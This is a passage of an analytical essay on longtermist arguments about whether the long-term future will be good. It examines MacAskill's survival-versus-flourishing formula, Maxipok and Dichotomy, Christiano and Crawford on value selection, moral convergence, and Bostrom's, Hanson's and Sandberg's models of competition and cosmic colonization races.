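If someone removed all the risk, S would rise to 1 and the gain would be (1−S)F. If someone made sure that a surviving civilization reached a best feasible future, F would rise to 1 and the gain would be S(1−F). The second gain is larger than the first by a factor of

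S(1−F) / ((1−S)F)

MacAskill's illustrative numbers are 0.8 for S and 0.1 for F, which he says are close to his own views. Removing the risk would gain 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and perfecting the future would gain 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. The factor is 361 with S at 0.95 and F at 0.05, but only about 1.9 with S at 0.65 and F at 0.5.

The factor depends on the benchmark as well as on the future, and the five-factor toy model can show by how much. The figures in the table are a new calculation from that model, not Forethought's own, with S held at 0.8. The expected value of a surviving future, before dividing by the benchmark, is 0.031 in every row.

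| Benchmark | Its value in the model | F | Flourishing gain ÷ Surviving gain | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum | 1 | 0.03 | about 125 | 0.08% |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 0.05 | about 78 | 0.6% |
| 90th percentile | 0.088 | 0.36 | about 7 | 21% |

Depending on the benchmark, the same set of futures can therefore make Flourishing look 125 times as big a problem as Surviving or only seven times as big. The essay uses the 99.9th percentile in this example, where the value is 0.48, although its definition calls for the 99.99th. That would give a factor of about 57. Each benchmark is valid for a different question, because "solving" Flourishing means reaching a much better future in the first row than in the last.

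One of MacAskill's comparisons doesn't have this problem. He notes that raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk. With S at 0.8, making the future a quarter better and making survival certain each multiply the expected value by 1.25, whatever the benchmark. This is a better guide to action than the factor of 36, which compares completely solving each problem, something nobody can do.

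The numbers also don't measure how hard either problem is. MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as Surviving and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but also 10 to 100 times as hard to make progress on. They conclude only that the two deserve priority of a similar order. The case for working on Flourishing would be much weaker if progress were 10,000 times as hard, and they say that difficulty is the most likely reason for the case to fail.

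They also point out that S and F may not be independent. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. F averages 10%. But if we learn that our efforts prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world, so the future we saved has an expected value of only 1.9%. In this example, work on survival is worth about a fifth of what the simple formula gives.

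### Are most futures either near-best or near-worthless?

Bostrom has proposed that people who want to do the most good impartially should maximize the chance of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb he calls Maxipok. He thought the idea of existential risk would be most useful if likely futures divided fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

MacAskill and Assadi use the name "Dichotomy" for a stricter version of this. They define it as the claim that probability is concentrated in two clusters of value, one near zero and one at some high value, and that no action can move a future out of both. If Dichotomy is true, there is little to gain from trying to make a surviving civilization somewhat better, because it will end up near the top or near the bottom anyway.

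If it is false, Maxipok can recommend the worse option. Suppose a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but would make civilization 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. If a surviving civilization without the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Under Maxipok, only the extra percentage point of survival counts, so the principle favors the government.

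They examine three defenses of Dichotomy. The first is that any decent civilization may eventually converge on something near-best, though this depends on what its members or rulers would aim at. The second is that value may have a low upper limit that most surviving civilizations would approach. But suffering seems to have no matching limit, so futures could still differ enormously in how bad they are. The third is that the best uses of resources may be so much better than the rest that any future without them is nearly worthless by comparison.

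They answer the last defense by pointing out that different groups may control different resources. If one group devotes 30% of the galaxies to the best possible use and the others create little value, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum. A slightly different division would make it 20% or 40%. So the possible futures could fill the whole range between the clusters, even if every individual use of resources is either excellent or nearly worthless. This seems to be their strongest argument, because it doesn't require knowing how fat the tail of value-efficiency is.

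Their other general argument is that we are uncertain about which forecast is right. If we give half our credence to a forecast with two clusters and half to one that is spread out, the combined forecast still has plenty of probability in the middle. They admit that this argument could fail if the best futures are vastly better when Dichotomy is true. But anyone who relies on that possibility should also consider even more extreme versions of it, and would end up basing their conclusions on the most extreme hypothesis.

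A narrow target doesn't imply Dichotomy, though both imply that most futures fall far short of the best. In the toy model, the target is narrow, since only 0.6% of futures are mostly great by the 99.99th percentile benchmark, but there is no second cluster of futures near the top. By the same calculation, about 56% of the expected value comes from futures worth between a tenth and a half of the benchmark, and only about 8% comes from the mostly-great ones, so someone who ignored everything between failure and near-perfection would miss most of the expected value.

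In the forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper from January 2026, one commenter objected that it attacks only a strong form of the principle. The commenter had also argued against the strong form, while roughly accepting Dichotomy, but thought Maxipok might still be a valuable heuristic. That objection seems right, though limited. A rule of thumb can be useful if it is usually close to the best advice, and the world government example shows only that Maxipok sometimes isn't.

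### What a fraction of the best can hide

While answering questions about the series in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* in April 2026, Moorhouse volunteered a problem with the way he and MacAskill had framed it, which he called a "missing mood". A common-sense utopia could achieve only a tiny fraction of the value of the best feasible future and still be wildly better than today's world, with real joy and freedom. But if we hear only the fraction, we may picture something barren and hollow. On a linear view, even a single perfect galaxy scores close to zero, because there are so many others.

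Another participant questioned whether the island should guide what we do. The commenter accepted that most plausible moral views make the target narrow, but preferred to think of society as a ship drifting through better and worse regions of the sea. Since Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that we will reach the island, the commenter suggested improving the ship so that it reliably moves into better waters. This is a good objection to planning around a near-best future, but a weaker objection to measuring prospects against one, because we can measure how far the ship has moved towards the island without expecting it to arrive. The objection also fits MacAskill's own advice to work towards a society that can guide itself to a good future instead of committing to one vision of it now.

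For anyone worried about s-risks, the bigger difficulty is that the argument leaves out negative futures. When a questioner suggested that the future might be neutral on average, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill had left them out to keep their argument focused, and that they didn't consider them very unlikely or unimportant. The *Supplement* likewise assumes that F is positive. If F were negative, raising the chance of survival would make things worse, and the factor of 36 would have no meaningful equivalent.

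A positive F, like a positive V, doesn't rule out suffering. An F of 0.1 might mean that every future is worth 0.1. It might also mean a 12% chance of a best feasible future, a 2% chance of one that is just as bad as the best is good, and a worthless future otherwise, since 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.1. In draft work, MacAskill personally estimates that bads such as suffering should get somewhere between four and ten times the weight of goods. At four times the weight, the second set of prospects is worth 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04. At ten times, it is worth 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08, which is worse than extinction.

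## Would the people or systems in control aim at what is best?

A civilization has a much better chance of hitting a narrow target if the people or systems in control are aiming at it. In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argued that many of them would be. He describes two reasons for hope. One is that future people will look after their own interests, bargain with each other and end up with a world that is good to live in. The other is that some will be altruists and will use their share of the resources to make the world as good as they can. He thinks most of the value will come from the altruists, and he expects them to have much more influence than they have today.

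Christiano argues that competition doesn't favor selfishness as such, though many people expect it to gradually weed out kindness. Any agent with a long-term aim has the same reasons to survive and expand, whatever the aim is. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. The altruist would gather resources just as eagerly as its rival, or work with others to stop it, and create the happy people later, because creating them first would let the rival take all the galaxies.

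History doesn't look much like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. One is that animals don't plan backwards from distant outcomes, so natural selection favored short-sighted drives to eat, fight and breed. The other is that people can't make accurate copies of their values. Children disagree with their parents, and a charitable foundation that grows has to hire new staff, who slowly shift its values back towards everyone else's. Both limits might disappear if people could build machines or organizations that plan for the long run and pass on their values intact.

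Christiano thinks that selection would favor patience in that case. Suppose patient investors start with 1% of all wealth and reinvest a 5% annual return, while everyone else spends most of the return and grows richer by only 1% a year. After a century the patient investors own about a third of all wealth, and after two centuries about 96%. Selection could favor patience in a similar way in politics, or through family size if people who care about the far future have more children to influence it.

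But a patient person could want almost anything, so Christiano asks what people want for the far future, apart from what they want for themselves soon. He thinks they give more generous answers about distant times, perhaps because they want others to approve. People mostly want to act on what they would believe after more thought, and dislike the idea of making hasty views permanent. He sympathizes with many people's hopes for the future even where they differ from his own. People who care especially about their family or nation rarely want to use a large part of civilization's resources on that family or nation.

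He admits these impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals. He concludes that if groups bargain successfully, a future based on humanity's long-term wishes would be only modestly worse than one based on his own values, by "perhaps a factor of 10, probably not a factor of 1000".

### How much could 1% do?

Christiano also thinks that altruists would create most of the future's value even if they held only 1% of the resources. The formula for the value of a future shows what this requires. Let a be the value-efficiency of the altruists' resources and b the average value-efficiency of everyone else's. If b isn't negative, the altruists create more than half of the value when

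0.01·a > 0.99·b

so a has to be more than 99 times b. In the earlier examples, the best use was worth 1 per unit and ordinary uses were worth 0.01, which barely meets the condition. Out of 100 units of resources, the altruists would get 1 unit of value and everyone else would get 0.99. If ordinary uses were worth 0.5, the altruists would create only about 2% of the total.

Christiano gives two reasons to expect a large gap. Self-interested people have little incentive to create as many happy people as their resources could support, and little incentive to make sure that new generations can enjoy life. They might spend nearly everything on machines that feel nothing, or create minds that crave survival without joy. This wouldn't matter if productive minds were always happy, but he finds it implausible that any law of nature guarantees this. These are good reasons to think a is larger than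 b, but they don't show that it is 99 times as large.

The 1% claim is also hard to reconcile with the factor of ten. If a future is worth a tenth of the best one, altruists with 1% of the resources could have created at most a tenth of its value. The claims are consistent if the altruists end up with more than 1%. For example, if they hold 9% and everyone else's resources produce a hundredth as much value per unit, the future is worth about a tenth of the best one and the altruists create about 90% of that. This may be roughly what Christiano had in mind, since he expects altruists to gain influence.

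If a small minority can create most of the value, a small amount of harm from everyone else can also cancel it. If b were −0.0101 instead of 0.01, the other 99% would cancel all the value the altruists created. So Christiano's conclusion depends on the majority being nearly harmless on average, which is hard to be sure of if they create minds without caring how those minds feel.

### Patient fanatics

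Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, challenges every step of Christiano's argument. It models how groups with different values grow, using the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

dx_i/dt = x_i · (f_i − f_avg)

Here x_i is group i's share of the population, f_i is the rate at which its values spread through children or persuasion, and f_avg is the average rate, weighted by each group's share. A group's share grows if its values spread faster than average and shrinks if they spread more slowly.

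In the favorable case there are only two groups. The altruists care about the far future and roughly share Christiano's values, while everyone else cares only about the near term. The altruists start at 1% of the population, and their values spread 10% faster. Crawford proves that if their values keep spreading faster, their share approaches 100%. By the equation, they need about 17 steps to reach 5% (Crawford's figure of seven seems to be a slip) and nearly 50 to reach half. A step could be a year or a decade. If their values spread 50% faster, they reach 60% in ten steps.

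The unfavorable case adds a group of fanatics, people devoted to an ideology such as Nazism or religious extremism. They care about the far future too, but would make it terrible by Christiano's standards. The table uses Crawford's rates and starting shares, and the later shares follow from the equation.

| Group | Rate | Start | Step 5.4 | Step 8.4 | Step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists | 1.5 | 1% | 12% | 20% | 5% |
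| Fanatics | 1.8 | 0.2% | 12% | 50% | 94% |
| Everyone else | 1 | 98.8% | 77% | 30% | under 1% |

The altruists do well at first, because most people belong to the slowest group. They peak at just over 20% and then decline as the fanatics take over.

When the rates are constant, the group with the highest rate eventually wins, however small it was at the start. If only one person in a billion were a fanatic, the fanatics would still overtake the altruists after about 54 steps. If we lower the fanatics' rate from 1.8 to 1.4, the altruists win instead. So the long-run result depends entirely on which group Crawford chooses to make fastest. The model does show that Christiano can't get from patience to good values without explaining why the good patient people would outgrow the bad ones, but it provides no evidence about which group would grow faster.

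Crawford agrees that no group is likely to stay ahead forever, and gives another example in which the lead keeps changing. Altruists start at 5% of the population and grow at a steady rate of 1.5, while ten fanatical groups start at 9.5% each. The fanatical groups take turns growing at a rate of 2, and those waiting their turn have a rate of 0.8. One fanatical group is therefore always growing faster than the altruists, but each group's rate averages only 0.92. After every fanatical group has had one turn, the altruists make up over 90% of the population.

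This seems closer to the history of movements such as Nazism and Maoism, which Crawford says grew quickly in times of fear and uncertainty. Their growth didn't last, but a movement with more powerful technology might seize control at its peak and prevent its own decline. Its average growth rate would then no longer matter.

Crawford also points out that a group's influence doesn't depend only on its size. Fanatics may be more willing to take power by force, while altruists may reason better and cooperate more. Caring about the future could also make altruists hesitate, because they know that the stakes are high, that they can foresee little and that some of their own values are likely to be wrong. People who think only about the next few years don't have these worries. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's withdrawal of the United States from the Paris climate agreement, which could have large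 long-term effects even if he gave them little thought. This is a good point about who changes the future, but it doesn't really show that short-term values will win, because the lasting side effects of short-sighted decisions aren't what anyone was aiming at.

A commenter on Christiano's post objected that values might change a great deal before anyone can build systems that preserve them. Christiano agreed that this could happen, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence, and put the chance that we would handle it above 50% but not as high as 90%. So selection for patience can help only if people get through that transition with reasonably good values.

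### Would people come to agree about what is best?

Forethought accepts that patient values could gain ground over time, but adds that patient people might be selfish or follow a misguided ideology. Selection for patient values also won't have time to work if people make the most important decisions soon. A more direct hope is that most people with power, given time to think, would reach an accurate view of what makes a future good and want to act on it. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a summary of the Forethought essay, reports that a surprising number of people believe something like this. Some even think a single ruler of the world would have a good chance of creating a near-best future.

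MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that the people or systems in control would aim at what is best. People agree on a lot today, but this is partly because dissenters face pressure to conform. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a divine revelation after years of pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could diverge as they do more, just as two people who start from the same spot could end up much further apart after walking 100 miles than after walking ten meters.

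Forethought describes reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time. A hundred times as much reflection would then leave them ten times as far apart. But this assumes that nothing draws them towards the same views, which people who expect agreement would deny.

People who think societies are drawn toward better values could point to moral progress as evidence. Most of the world has turned against slavery, and even dictatorships now tend to call themselves democracies. Forethought replies that we judge the past by values that the same history gave us, so history will naturally seem to have moved toward them. Much of this progress also happened because mistreated groups campaigned for themselves, but chickens can't do that, and people could design digital minds that never complain.

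Whether there is a pull toward what is best may depend on what morality is. Moral realists think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone believes, and antirealists deny this. If realism is true, there is a moral truth for careful thinkers to agree on, but it might be strange and unwelcome. On some versions of realism, anyone who believes an act is wrong has at least some motivation to avoid it. People might then refuse to learn moral truths that would make them act against their own interests. On other versions, people could learn the truth and not care, much as many of us believe we ought to give more to charity but don't.

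If antirealism is true, what is best may depend on what each person would want after an ideal process of reflection. This makes it easier to see why people would act on their conclusions, but they may not reach the same ones, because they start with different intuitions and can choose different ways to reflect. Even two people who both become classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of minds produce it most efficiently and which of a vast number of possible experiences is best. If value-efficiency is fat-tailed, even a small disagreement on these questions would matter a great deal.

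Some antirealists expect agreement anyway, because every mind is drawn to some experiences and repelled by others. Forethought points out that people already value partly unpleasant experiences, such as sad films and hard exercise. Other readers expected that, after reflection, they would still want people like themselves to get what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a six-year-old's certainty that he and a classmate will be best friends forever. I think the argument against exact agreement works well, but exact agreement is necessary only if the target is narrow. On an easygoing view, people could disagree about the best kind of bliss and still create a mostly-great future.

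Very capable AI advisers could help by correcting factual mistakes. For example, two people who disagree about whether to legalize euthanasia may disagree only about what would happen if it were legal. But Forethought notes that politicians tend to choose advisers who already share their outlook, and other people might do the same with AI. People may also be unwilling to follow advice they would eventually accept. If you suspected that after thousands of years of reflection you would no longer put your partner's interests above a stranger's, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

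### Does it matter who is in control?

Many people think that humans would agree with each other after enough reflection, but that AIs and aliens wouldn't agree with us. Forethought finds this less plausible than either broad agreement or almost no agreement. If the target is very narrow, the values that humans share are too vague to guide all of us to it. Something about the world itself would have to guide us, such as an unusually strong argument or a quality of experience that anyone who had it would recognize as good, and that would probably guide at least some AIs and aliens too.

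This affects whether a future run by AI would be a failure. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse contrasts people who think a great future must be recognizably human with others who think it must be radically different, perhaps with different kinds of beings in charge. Human control is less important for securing good values if many kinds of minds would agree on what is good after reflection. But if hardly any would agree, even a human-run future could be nearly worthless by most humans' standards.

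MacAskill and Moorhouse think we should mostly act as if agreement is possible, even though in the pessimistic case it might seem that we should each try to get as much power as possible. Forethought gives an example of someone with a billionth of the world's power, who in the pessimistic case expects the future to achieve a hundred-millionth of what it would if they had all the power. Becoming a hundred times as powerful would raise this to a millionth. If instead many kinds of minds would agree, and a surviving future would have 10% of the value of the best feasible one, this person could do about as much good by raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000, since 10% of 0.00001 is also a millionth. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a career devoted to raising the chance of survival could achieve more than this. They acknowledge that the argument fails for anyone who is already extremely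 powerful.

Concentrating power is a gamble even if the ruler isn't especially bad. Suppose 1% of people would end up with the right values, everyone else would create nothing of value, and value is linear in resources. If everyone has equal power and nobody trades, the future is worth 1% of the maximum. If one person chosen at random has all the power, there is a 1% chance of the maximum and a 99% chance of nothing, so the expected value is the same. In the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, OscarD pointed out that concentration lowers the expected value if having 10% of power in good hands is less than ten times as good as having 1%. Trade between groups could make this true. He added that people who seek power probably have worse values than average, so the expected value would probably be lower under a real dictator than under a randomly chosen one.

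### Would enormous wealth make people generous?

There is an argument for optimism that doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Most people have some wish to do good, but they want other things more. After they have bought most of what they want for themselves, more spending on themselves does little for them, so they might give the rest away. Forethought represents this as

U = f(x) + y

where x is what someone spends on themselves, y is what they spend on doing good, and each extra unit of x adds less than the one before. For example, let f(x) be 100·ln(x), so that the next unit of x adds about 100/x. Someone with 50 units keeps all of it. Beyond 100 units, spending on others is worth more to them, so someone with 1,000 units gives away 90% and someone with a million gives away 99.99%.

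Nothing in the formula requires y to be altruistic. Forethought suggests that people might want to own galaxies as collector's items, build more and more shrines to themselves, or have more blissful copies of themselves. They might also want larger works of art than their rivals have, and then no amount would be enough. Suppose someone has two wishes that never level off, one to do good and one to collect galaxies, and a unit spent on collecting gives them 1% more satisfaction than a unit spent on doing good. In the model, they would spend everything beyond their first 99 or so units on galaxies and nothing on doing good. This is too extreme, since real people often divide their money between causes, but extra wealth could still go to whichever wish levels off most slowly, even if the wish to do good is almost as strong.

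Forethought cites billionaires as evidence that wealth doesn't make people generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at an assumed return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. The $50 billion is a rough estimate, based on the fact that people with more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022 and billionaires own around a quarter of that group's wealth.

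The 6% figure is only weak evidence about what billionaires want. Forethought notes that they reinvest most of their income, and that giving may make up 20–50% of what they spend. Christiano's argument also implies that patient altruists would save now in order to do more later, and while saving they would look just like people who cared only about getting richer. Even so, billionaires have far more than they need to live in luxury, and most haven't become full-time philanthropists.

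OscarD suggested that people who are richer, happier and better educated have more time and energy to think about ethics, and that a few people who seek moral truth could slowly influence everyone else. Moorhouse answered that, for the very rich, thinking about ethics still competes with other leisure activities. He also worried that the most persuasive moral views might not be the most accurate. OscarD replied that if persuasiveness were merely unrelated to accuracy, people could still gradually move toward the truth, since at least some would be pushing in that direction. This reply seems reasonable for a civilization that stays open to argument for a very long time, but less so for one that settles its values early.

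### What if nobody aims at the good?

People who think only of themselves might still make the future mostly great, if they know what is good for them. Very few people have ever tried to make the whole world rich, but it is much richer than it was a few centuries ago, because people who want money for themselves often gain by trading and working together.

Forethought thinks selfish people could end up seeking the same experiences that an altruist would want them to have, if two things are true. The value of a future would have to be the total well-being of everyone in it, and people who had the best experiences would have to recognize them as good. But the best experiences might be so alien that nobody could have them and remain the same person, just as a bat couldn't experience a human life and still be a bat. Selfish people would then have no reason to create other beings who could have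 those experiences.

The people or systems in control might not even do what is best for themselves. If well-being is nothing but pleasure, the best life may be one of constant bliss with little else in it, and many people would refuse that life. Forethought thinks it might be reasonable for them to refuse.

Some things that are good in themselves may be useful for other purposes. Almost any ambitious civilization would want knowledge and engineering, for example, so if these are valuable in themselves, the future would contain a lot of value even if nobody pursued them for that reason. But people usually produce less of something if they want it only because it is useful. Someone who loves owning books will end up with far more of them than someone who buys books only to be well-read. A civilization might likewise stop seeking knowledge once it had learned everything it could use, even if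 further knowledge were valuable in itself.

Even if these arguments are right, self-interest could still make the future wonderful by today's standards. They only cast doubt on whether it would achieve most of the possible value. Self-interest could well be enough on a view that counts a happy, free Solar System as nearly perfect. But on a linear view, achieving most of the possible value requires somebody to want to fill the other galaxies with good lives, and self-interest gives hardly anyone a reason to do that.

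### From under 1% to 5–10%

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. Forethought reports that he raised this to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, then lowered it slightly to 5–10% after studying them in more depth. The estimate rose mainly because of the possibility that a minority will reach the right values and then make deals with everyone else, which he thinks is more likely than most people coming to agree.

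MacAskill's estimate is close to Christiano's factor of ten, which would make the future worth about 10% of the best one by Christiano's standards. Both estimates assume successful bargaining, but Christiano expects people's long-term values to be fairly similar after reflection, whereas MacAskill expects them to differ widely. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Both figures are also informal guesses. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the increase applies only if we set s-risks aside, which they call "a big caveat".

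The change still makes a big difference to priorities. If the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future is worth 1% of the best feasible one, perfecting the future would gain 396 times as much as removing the extinction risk. The factor falls to 76 if a surviving future is worth 5% of the best, and to 36 if it is worth 10%, as in MacAskill's example. Raising the estimate from 1% to 5–10% also makes preventing extinction five to ten times as valuable, because the future it saves is worth more.

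## What if competition steers the future and nobody chooses it?

A group can have good values and still have no influence over the future. If rivals take its resources, or if it has to copy their methods to keep up, the outcome depends on which methods win, so the optimizer is a process rather than an agent. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen".

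An evolutionary future isn't bad by definition. A future with competition isn't always evolutionary, since a society that sets up markets or elections for a purpose has chosen to have them. A future that results from a compromise isn't evolutionary either, if the powerful groups would have accepted that compromise in a negotiation beforehand.

The main historical example is the spread of farming, which left early farmers sicker and worse fed than foragers. Jared Diamond called it "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody made the decision. Foragers on different continents had no way to agree to keep foraging.

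Farming societies eventually industrialized, and most people now live longer and are much richer than early farmers were. So a change that nobody chose can turn out well, or at least give way to something better. Assadi describes two ways a future unchosen change might be permanent. Technology might stop improving, so that whatever wins the competition keeps winning. Or competition might change what people want, so that by the time they could choose, they would no longer want what we would have chosen.

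### What competition could remove

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines two such futures. Both involve uploads, minds copied from brains onto computers. In the first, uploads hire specialized software to do their arithmetic, then to talk for them, and finally to make decisions about their lives. More efficient rivals gradually replace those who insist on doing these things themselves. The economy could end up rich and technologically advanced, with nobody conscious in it. In the second, minds stay conscious but do dull, repetitive work all the time, because anyone who stops for music or friendship falls behind.

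In the formula for the value of a future, the first of these has a value-efficiency of about zero everywhere. The second could have a negative value-efficiency if the work is unpleasant enough.

Bostrom doesn't predict either. He wants to undermine the belief that evolution can be trusted because it has gone well so far. Even if evolution had gone badly on nearly every planet, the few observers who existed would still look back on a history of success. Bostrom also doubts that art and play will survive as ways of showing off, as the peacock's tail has, because uploads could copy themselves without attracting a mate, and an auditor could check their abilities using fewer resources than a display would.

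Bostrom also points out that "outcompeted" has two meanings. Happy, playful minds might lose their resources and die out, or they might keep what they have while everyone else grows. On a linear view, keeping one galaxy of happy minds while rivals took the rest would still lose almost all of the possible value, and Bostrom questions whether the happy minds could keep even that galaxy in the long run.

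Life today doesn't look much like this. People in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, and many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks relaxing the rules would make those countries more competitive. Assadi gives two reasons this freedom from competition might be temporary. First, limited resources can't support endless growth in income, so population could catch up with it. Bostrom thinks the number of uploads could double in days, which would make this much easier. Second, technology now changes too quickly for the institutions best suited to one period to take over before the next, but they would have time if technology settled down.

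### Three ways to stay in charge

Assadi thinks any one of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent groups, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers.

A world government could ban practices that give their users an edge but that nobody wants. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a broader concept, the "singleton", as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of the world. In the 2004 paper he argued that if competition leads somewhere terrible by default, only a singleton can save us. He thought we had no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that competition does lead there.

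The historical evidence on world government is mixed. Human societies have grown from small bands to superpowers, but no state has ruled the whole world. A world government could form by agreement or conquest. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to 95%. But several countries might accelerate together, and a poor country with nuclear weapons can resist a much richer one. The government would also have to last. The international relations theories that Jebari and Adler use give some reason to expect a common system within centuries, but little reason to expect it to survive for millions of years.

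Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved over one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves. Countries have also cooperated to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Rivals with more at stake often can't trust each other. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory 60–40 and avoid the fighting, but the stronger country would then be even stronger and could try to take the rest. Future rivals might solve this by jointly building machines that enforce their treaties, though better technology might help cheats as much as it helps inspectors. Assadi is wary of relying on such machines, and cites a 2015 contest in which programmers had to hide a flaw in harmless-looking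 software for nuclear inspections. The winning program would have accepted an object containing very little nuclear material as a real weapon.

The third condition removes the need to agree. The Andaman Islanders could go on foraging because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Something similar may happen in space, since the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other in tens of billions of years. This matters for Bostrom's argument because a singleton isn't the only remedy if defence is easy enough. But easy defence protects only what a group already holds, so a group that is safe at home can still lose the race for empty galaxies.

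### How likely is an evolutionary future?

Assadi doesn't estimate the probability, but gives a formula for a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If each condition has a 50% chance of holding when the earlier ones fail, the chance that all three fail is 12.5%. If each has an 80% chance, it is 0.8%. These figures assume that humanity survives and stays in control of its AI systems. If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, the 12.5% falls to 10%.

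Because the later probabilities are conditional, multiplying three separate guesses will probably overstate the danger. Weapons that favor defenders make the world harder to conquer, so if no world government has formed, defense is more likely to be strong.

The formula also assumes that without any of the three conditions, an evolutionary future is certain. Assadi presents this as a view someone might take, and it seems too strong. Competition changes a population only if its members differ enough, pass on their differences and compete for enough generations. Rivals who used machines to preserve their values exactly might compete for a very long time without much change in what any of them wanted. Competition might also happen to reward something people would have chosen anyway.

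So we need a fourth factor, the chance that unrestrained competition leads somewhere almost nobody would choose. If that is 60%, the 12.5% falls to 7.5%. Another omission makes the estimate too low, because a world government might do nothing about competition or might collapse after a few thousand years. The product is therefore a useful rough estimate, but not a minimum. It does support Assadi's main claim, that we would have to be very confident about some specific things to dismiss the possibility.

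### A race that burns what it wins

The economist Robin Hanson has worked out in the most detail what a race to colonize the stars would select for. His *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an unsettled star system, so the first to arrive gets it. Colonists vary in what they want, and each colony grows for a while before it launches probes to found new ones. Most probes are destroyed on the way.

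Let N be the number of probes a colony launches, and A the number it has to launch for one to survive. The colonists at the very front of the wave will be those whose ancestors had the highest average speed, counting the time they spent at each stop, subject to

N / A ≥ 1

Suppose a colony could expect two of its probes to succeed. It could launch a little earlier or aim a little further and still expect at least one success, and colonies that did so would pull ahead of the rest. This continues until each colony at the front founds, on average, exactly one more, and the growth of a whole star system goes into replacing lost probes. Colonies would also put a lot of resources into tougher probes. If only one in a trillion survives a journey, halving the rate of loss along the way raises this to one in a million.

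Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched, because resources that take a long time to exploit are no use to someone in a hurry. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, adds that a few settlers would probably stay behind, since leaving them would barely slow a colony down, and that they would be hard to dislodge once established. An evolutionary future would therefore not necessarily be ruthless, because most of the settled universe would lie far behind the front, and its character could depend on whatever those few settlers happened to want.

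He estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. That is too high to ignore, but it is not a forecast that the race will happen.

One of the assumptions is that no probe can reliably travel a million light-years in a single trip. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, assumes much longer journeys and finds that the mass of one solar system would be enough to send over 5,000 tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe at about 96% of the speed of light. If so, the race would use very little of the available matter, and there would be few generations of probes for selection to work on. His figure requires perfect conversion of matter into energy, so it is close to a physical limit. Even if real engines were thousands of times less efficient, the fuel would still be a tiny fraction of the matter the probes could reach.

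Sandberg allows for one wasteful case, in which two rivals have already reached the highest possible speed and each might launch huge numbers of extra probes to improve its odds. He also warns that without good ground rules, colonies might use up resources too early and lose a factor of 10^30. That figure comes from the argument for waiting until the universe cools, which Bennett and colleagues seem to have refuted.

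A race can lower the value of the future by using up resources and by changing how the rest are divided among the best, ordinary and harmful uses. The table applies the formula to the mixed society from the earlier examples, which starts with 100 units of resources. As before, each unit is worth 1 in the best use, 0.01 in ordinary uses and −1 in harmful uses. The numbers are invented, and the shares are of the resources left after the race.

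| Case | Burned for speed | Best use | Ordinary uses | Harmful uses | Expansion and defence | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 0% | 5% | 94% | 1% | 0% | 4.94 |
| A cheap race | 1% | 5% | 94% | 1% | 0% | 4.89 |
| An expensive race | 50% | 5% | 64% | 1% | 30% | 2.32 |
| A cheap race that only expanders win | 1% | 0% | 69% | 1% | 30% | −0.31 |

Burning half of all resources does less damage here than losing the small group that used its share well. So even if Sandberg is right about fuel, we still have to ask whose values would be more likely to win the race.

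### Is concern about suffering a handicap?

One argument is that competition would favor people who don't care about suffering. It starts from the claim that groups whose values encourage expansion will control more of the universe than other groups. This is nearly true by definition when groups compete for empty space, but it matters only if the competition lasts long enough and the groups differ enough.

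One argument is that concern about suffering slows expansion. A group that wants to fill the galaxies with happiness, and doesn't mind what suffering it causes, can leave at once. A group that also wants to avoid suffering has to check whether the minds that run its probes can suffer, and whether its expansion will start wars or give cruel people more power. By the time it has finished, the other group may be far ahead.

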